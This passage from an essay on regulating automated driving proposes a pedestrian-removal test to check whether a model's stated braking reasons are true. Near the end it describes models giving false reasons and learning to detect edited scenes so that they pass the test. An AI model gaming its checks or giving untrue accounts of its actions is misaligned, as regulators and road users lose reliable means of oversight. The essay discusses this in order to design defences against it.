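US incident reporting rules already cover both automated driving and systems that a driver must supervise, so they apply to Tesla customers' cars as well as robotaxis. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked to extend this reporting for three years with fewer demands on companies. In a later notice, it asked for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the earlier approval had lapsed. The agency says the changes focus the reporting more closely on safety-critical information.

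In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party on automated vehicles that the country's national regulation would build on the draft global rules and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Those could be stricter driving tests, more documents about the model, or both.

### Testing behaviour instead of explaining it

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that Regulation 2022/1426 largely works around the opacity of driving systems. Eriksson starts from three forms of opacity described by the sociologist Jenna Burrell: corporate secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the difficulty of following how machine learning reaches its results. Eriksson adds a fourth form, the opacity of behaviour that emerges only when a car interacts with an open physical environment. Engineers who fully understood a network might therefore still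 be surprised by how the car behaves on a real street.

In Eriksson's analysis, the EU responds by restricting where and when a system may drive, and by testing how the whole vehicle behaves in chosen scenarios instead of examining the mechanisms of its components. Authorities keep monitoring the system after approval, so testing and deployment are no longer clearly separate. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty and that members of the public have become subjects in a continuing experiment.

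The regulation's text mostly supports this reading. The clause on how inputs affect behaviour counts against it, but only weakly if authorities accept vague descriptions. The annual cap of 1,500 vehicles per type also kept the experiment small, at least until the EU lifted the cap for valet parking.

Some of this experiment would be necessary even with a readable model. One possible safety target in the regulation is one death per ten million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets it, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. Waymo's 270 million miles, at an assumed average of 20 mph, amount to less than half that many hours. No manufacturer could collect that much evidence before putting cars on public roads.

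There is a good case for regulating how a vehicle behaves. A braking test works for both modular pipelines and end-to-end models, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasive a manufacturer's saliency maps are. Explanation methods are not yet reliable enough for regulators to use in deciding whether a car may be sold. Regulators can also act on what they observe. Waymo's cars could be seen from the street passing school buses illegally, and this led to a recall without anyone having to establish what the network had computed.

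Simple measures of behaviour may also give early warnings. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a study that the European Commission presented in October 2026, based on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the road user ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883. The gap naturally shrinks just before many collisions, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. But distance is easy to measure and doesn't depend on any account of the model's reasoning.

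Behavioural rules are much less useful to someone the car has hit. A collision rate per million kilometres does not show what went wrong in a particular crash. Even when the circumstances are enough to judge the driving, a court may need to know why the system acted as it did to decide whether the carmaker, a software supplier or a remote operator was at fault, and whether other cars still have the same defect. If the car did not save the necessary data, the court cannot obtain them by ordering disclosure.

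Liability law can compensate a victim without a full explanation. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court presumes the defect unless the manufacturer rebuts it. The victim may then be paid while the cause of the crash remains unknown, which does not help prevent similar crashes.

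Regulators can therefore approve cars on their behaviour and still demand much fuller crash records. A new UN group on event data recorders was scheduled to hold its first session on November 30, 2026. Under its proposed mandate, as described by GlobalAutoRegs, the group would draft requirements for recorders in automated vehicles and consider whether recorders should store more kinds of data, trigger more reliably and survive fires.

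### The UN group on AI

WP.29 set up a separate group on artificial intelligence in March 2025, after a proposal by the UK and Germany. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group*, the group was to list uses of AI in regulated safety systems, agree on definitions, review existing research and standards, and prepare a reference document of guiding questions and answers. It had no mandate to write binding requirements, although the EU's representative insisted that its work should not rule them out.

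The group was due to report within about a year. In March 2026, WP.29 revised the group's terms of reference because the first plan had been too ambitious. The European Commission questioned whether the new terms would still meet several countries' needs. Sweden supported them but pointed out that someone would eventually have to clarify how approval authorities should assess AI. Under the EU clause on inputs, for example, an authority may receive a description of how camera images affect braking and have no agreed way to check it.

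At the group's twelfth session, in October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI Management System". According to GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would regulate a company's processes for handling data, developing and testing models, controlling changes and monitoring cars in use. The aim is to avoid AI tests for each product and a new approval for each model update. An auditor could check whether a company looks for false cues, such as hazard lights, but would have to test the model itself to find out whether an update had introduced one.

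Japan addressed end-to-end models more directly in the October paper mentioned above, which it presented to the group that drafted the UN rules. The paper says that it is hard to see how these models make decisions, to reproduce those decisions, and to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has requested a mandate that foresees at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. A binding requirement for end-to-end models could therefore be more than two years away.

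According to a UK paper from September 2026, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing whether a manufacturer has met them. A duty to explain a driving model would have little force without such a provision.

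## How an explanation requirement could be tested

A regulator that required carmakers to explain their driving models would need a way to check the explanations. When the UK and Germany proposed the UN group on AI, they argued that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop such systems, according to UNECE's *AI* (2025). Several organisations have written criteria that could form part of such a frame. Most check whether a car keeps certain records, offers a certain function or detects objects accurately enough, so a car could pass all of these checks and still give a false reason for braking.

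### The Molly problem

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, ran a focus group on AI for driving from 2020 to 2022. The group worked from an imagined crash, which ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) calls the Molly problem. A young girl called Molly is crossing the road alone when an empty self-driving vehicle hits her. There are no witnesses, so any account of the crash has to come from the vehicle.

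In *AGI Road Safety*, the group's chair, Balcombe (2022), divides that account into four questions: whether the software understood the situation, whether it understood the hazards, whether it took the correct action to reduce them, and whether the outcome complied with the 1968 road traffic convention, under which road users must not endanger people. A public survey gathered views on what the software should be able to recall.

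| Information about the crash | Share who expect the software to recall it |
|---|---|
| Time and place of the collision | 99% for each |
| Speed at the collision | 98% |
| When it identified the risk of a collision | 93% |
| Whether it detected Molly, and when | 96% for each |
| Whether it detected her as a human, and when | 91% and 90% |
| Whether it took action to avoid harm, when, and what | 98%, 97% and 96% |
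| Similar information about near misses | 88% |

In a survey, 73% of respondents said they would ban software that can't recall such information from driving, 12% would not, and 15% were unsure. The survey had 300 responses when its organisers discussed it at a 2020 summit, according to AI for Good's *Self-driving cars*. They had circulated it before a panel discussion there, so the respondents may have cared about the subject more than most people do.

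A log could contain all these facts, but none of them is a cause. Suppose a car detects Molly as a human two seconds before impact, but starts braking a fifth of a second later because of a van's hazard lights. Its log could supply every item in the table, and a reader would naturally assume that the car braked for her. Uber's log from Tempe could also have supplied most of the items, although the car drove badly.

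ITU's 2021 report, which is not binding, goes further than the survey. Under it, a developer should show how the car predicted Molly's movements, what other risks it was tracking, and why its behaviour led to a collision. The report also suggests that auditors test the car in Molly's situation and in variants of it, which is the closest precedent for the test proposed below.

The group also proposed a common format in which every car would report the position, speed and class of each object around it. An end-to-end model could produce that list as an extra output, so a correct entry for Molly wouldn't prove that the planned path depended on it. ITU's *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023) leaves the safety metrics and thresholds to future work.

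Application has been limited. When ITU (2020) presented the problem to the UN working party on automated vehicles, Canada's representative stressed the need to avoid overlapping work. GlobalAutoRegs mentions a later ITU report on setting up projects at three existing sites to check automated vehicles against the survey's results, but gives no findings from those projects. The proposed data format was still "under study" in September 2024, according to the work programme entry for ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022).

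### The levels of IEEE 7001

The engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7001, a general standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, in March 2022. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which gives a system separate grades from 0 to 5 for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. These are the draft's levels for robots, shortened, for two of the groups.

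| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and replays the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in an open or industry format, with high-level decisions |
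| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

An assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has the property that a level requires. That makes the levels easy to check, but a system can have a "why" function that gives wrong answers. For instance, ORION's written reasons usually agree with its driving, even though the meaning of those reasons doesn't affect how it drives. The draft defines transparency as honest information about causes and excludes false information, but Winfield and colleagues don't describe a test that would detect a false reason.

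The minimum for compliance is also very low. A system needs only level 1 for one group, so a car with a suitable manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues say that calling a system "compliant" without listing its levels would be misleading. They apply the draft to two fictional products, a robot teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner for hospitals, and hope that others will write more specific versions for fields such as autonomous vehicles.

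### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a specification from the International Organization for Standardization. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification instead helps each project build its own argument that its AI is safe.

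*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of the specification's requirements. Developers must set pass and fail criteria for every test of an AI component. They must also provide evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and give grounds for confidence that it has no "unintended functionality". Braking for hazard lights would be an example.

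Hawkins works through part of the specification for a stop-sign detector. The detector must find a sign in 95% of frames where one stands within 80 metres on the car's path, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. People who did not develop the model assemble the final test images, including some with artificial fog. The chosen model reached the required accuracy until the fog exceeded half its maximum strength.

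These criteria are numerical, but they measure accuracy. A detector that responded partly to the junction behind a stop sign could score well on them unless the test images included enough junctions without signs. The example shows that engineers can apply the specification to a learned component, but not that a carmaker has used it to establish why a car braked.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, also relies on a safety case. The case has to cover the learned components, but the developer sets the pass thresholds. UL's *Advance safety in AI-based mobility* (2024) includes the standard in a machine learning course for automotive safety staff. This suggests some use of the standard, but teaching it is very different from testing a model's reasons.

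### A test for "the car braked for the pedestrian"

A regulator could turn this claim into a prediction. If the car braked for the pedestrian, it should brake much less in the same scene without her, and removing something irrelevant should make little difference. Manalu and colleagues have already erased objects that driving models named in their reasons. A control object and a pass mark fixed in advance would make that kind of experiment usable as a requirement:

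1. An independent tester collects recordings in which a pedestrian enters the car's path and the model plans to slow by at least 10 km/h within two seconds. The tester uses the first such plan, because in later ones the car's own falling speed might be enough to keep the model braking.
2. The tester makes a copy of each scene without the pedestrian, erasing her, her shadow and her reflections from every sensor and from every earlier frame that the model uses.
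3. In a second copy, the pedestrian stays and the tester erases an irrelevant object that takes up about the same area of the image, such as a litter bin on the far pavement.
4. The tester runs the same version of the model on all three scenes, with the same route, speed history and random numbers, and compares the planned speeds.

Let S be the planned slowing, which is the car's present speed minus its planned speed after two seconds. The share of the slowing that depends on an erased object is

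dependence = (S_original − S_edited) / S_original

In this example, a scene passes if the dependence on the pedestrian is at least 50% and the dependence on the bin is between −10% and 10%. The numbers below are invented. Two models approach the parked van at 40 km/h, and both plan to slow to 15 km/h.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned speed, original scene | 15 km/h | 15 km/h |
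| Planned speed, pedestrian erased | 37 km/h | 17 km/h |
| Planned speed, bin erased | 16 km/h | 16 km/h |
| Dependence on the pedestrian | 88% | 8% |
| Dependence on the bin | 4% | 4% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Model B was braking for something other than its stated reason. The test shows this even if nobody suspects the hazard lights, though it doesn't identify them as the cause. Unlike a deletion test, it doesn't need a saliency map.

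Both thresholds are matters of judgement. Requiring all the slowing to disappear would be a mistake, because a careful driver might slow a little beside a van even with nobody in view. The regulator should fix them before seeing any results, since a maker could otherwise argue for whichever thresholds its model meets.

### How many scenes are enough

One scene says little about the next. If a model fails a proportion p of all such scenes, its chance of passing n independent ones without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably open, at 95% confidence:

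(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 scenes without a failure, the tester can therefore say that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Saying that it is probably below 0.1% would take 3,000 scenes without a failure. If one failure is allowed, the upper bound is about 4.7 divided by the number of scenes, so the tester would need roughly 475 scenes to support the 1% claim.

Suppose the regulator demands no failures in 300 scenes. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, which is better than required, would pass only about 22% of the time. A larger set of scenes with a few permitted failures would reject fewer good models, but would take more work to edit.

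The scenes also have to be independent and drawn from the conditions the claim covers. Three hundred frames of one pedestrian are closer to one trial than to 300. If 300 scenes came from only 30 streets and the model performed the same in every scene from a given street, the bound would be about 10% rather than 1%. Scenes filmed on dry days would not support a claim about rain.

### Objections

**Edited images may be unrealistic.** Erasing a pedestrian can leave a smear that the model may react to. Erasing the litter bin is only a partial check, because a smear on the far pavement probably matters less than one in the car's lane. A better check is to erase the pedestrian and then paste her back into the repaired background. If the plan is no longer close to the original, the editing has disturbed the model and the scene is unusable. The tester can also film a test track with and without a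 dummy, erase the dummy from the first recording, and compare the plans for the edited road and the truly empty one. Cars that combine cameras with lidar and radar are harder to test, because the tester must remove the pedestrian consistently from all three. Paired runs on a track may be more reliable for those cars.

**The car may have had two good reasons to brake.** If the car ahead is also braking, either cue alone may be enough to make the model brake, or it may need both. The invented figures below show the planned slowing of two such models.

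| Scene | Either reason is enough | Both reasons are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and brake lights | 25 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Brake lights only | 25 km/h | 2 km/h |
| Pedestrian only | 24 km/h | 3 km/h |
| Neither | 2 km/h | 2 km/h |

The simple test wrongly fails the model that would brake for a lone pedestrian and wrongly passes the one that would barely slow for her. The tester can correct this by removing the brake lights before running the test. The first model then still slows by 24 km/h, and 92% of that depends on the pedestrian. The second no longer slows by the required 10 km/h, so it fails. This method works only for reasons for slowing that the tester can identify, so when a model fails a scene, the tester should look for other causes before concluding that it ignores pedestrians.

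The test would work even if makers refused to hand over their models, because it uses only inputs and outputs. A maker could keep the model on its own computers, receive the scenes and return the trajectories. The tester would then have to confirm that this is the same model the cars use. It could do this by including unedited recordings from customers' cars among the scenes and comparing the returned trajectories with those the cars logged at the time. This check would still need the maker's cooperation, because the recordings must match the sensors of that type of car and the log must include planned trajectories, which current EU rules don't require.

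**A test result applies to only one version of the software**, so the test has to be easy to repeat after an update. Most of the work is in editing the scenes, which the tester does once. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds per plan, so running 300 scenes in three versions each would take about a minute and a half. Such a test would fit in the section of ISO/PAS 8800 on validating and approving a model again after retraining.

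Repeated attempts, however, make it more likely that a bad model passes by chance. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 new scenes without a failure. If a maker tried 20 equally bad versions, each on new scenes, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 63%. The regulator should count every attempt, including failed ones, and ask for more scenes after a failure.

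Makers will train their models to pass the test. A model might learn from edited scenes to brake when a pedestrian is present and drive on when she isn't, which is what the regulator wants. But it might instead learn to recognise the editing and drive on wherever it detects a repaired background. Scenes in which the pedestrian has been removed and then pasted back would expose this, because the model would detect the repair and drive on even though she is there. The tester should also keep the scenes secret, replace them regularly and vary the editing software. A model could still become reliable for pedestrians while depending on false cues for cyclists, so the regulator shouldn't announce which kinds of object it will test.

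### What the test adds to scenario testing

In an ordinary scenario test, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the tester checks whether the car avoids her. Models A and B would both pass if the van's hazard lights were on. Switching the lights off would expose model B, but a tester would have to think of hazard lights first. In the removal test, the tester erases the pedestrian, and if the model still brakes, something else caused the braking. The main advantage of this test is that the tester does not need to guess the cue in advance, which matters most for false cues that nobody has thought of.

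The removal test cannot replace scenario testing. A model that brakes entirely because of the pedestrian would pass the removal test even if it braked too late, as a car would at 40 km/h if she appeared 12 metres ahead. The test also starts from scenes in which the model slowed, so it doesn't cover pedestrians the model missed, and Molly may have been one of them. If a regulator could require only one kind of test, it should choose scenarios, since a car that hits people is unacceptable even if it brakes for the right reasons. Removal tests are worth adding because a model that passes the scenarios for the wrong reason is likely to fail on streets that don't resemble them.

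### Passengers, engineers and courts

Kuznietsov and colleagues distinguish three groups: developers, who need transparency to find faults; users, whose trust should match what the car can do; and regulators, who have to audit it. The same edited scenes could serve several of these purposes, but with different questions and pass marks.

A passenger can't rerun a model during a journey, so they need to know how often the car's stated reasons are true. A tester could sample 300 occasions when the car displayed a message that it was braking for a pedestrian, and run the removal test on each. If all 300 passed, the message would probably be false less than 1% of the time. But a message such as "braking for a hazard" might never be false and still give a passenger very little information. A second test would therefore have to check that people understand the message, for example by asking them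 to predict what the car will do next, as Zemni and colleagues did with their counterfactual images.

The failed scenes are more useful to an engineer than a pass mark. The engineer will want to keep editing them, erasing the van, then its lights, then the lane markings, until the model stops braking. Access to the model's internal activity would help with this, though the regulator's test doesn't require it.

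A court usually has to decide about one crash, so the 3/n rule doesn't help, and a 1% failure rate across other scenes wouldn't show whether this case was one of the failures. The court's expert would need a record complete enough to rerun the model exactly, and would then change one detail at a time. Moving the pedestrian by 10 centimetres or slightly altering the brightness would show whether the result was stable or specific to one image.

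If the car never braked, erasing the victim from the scene would be pointless because there is no braking to explain. The expert would instead look for the defect by finding the smallest change to the scene that would have made the car stop, using edits like those suggested for the Tempe crash.
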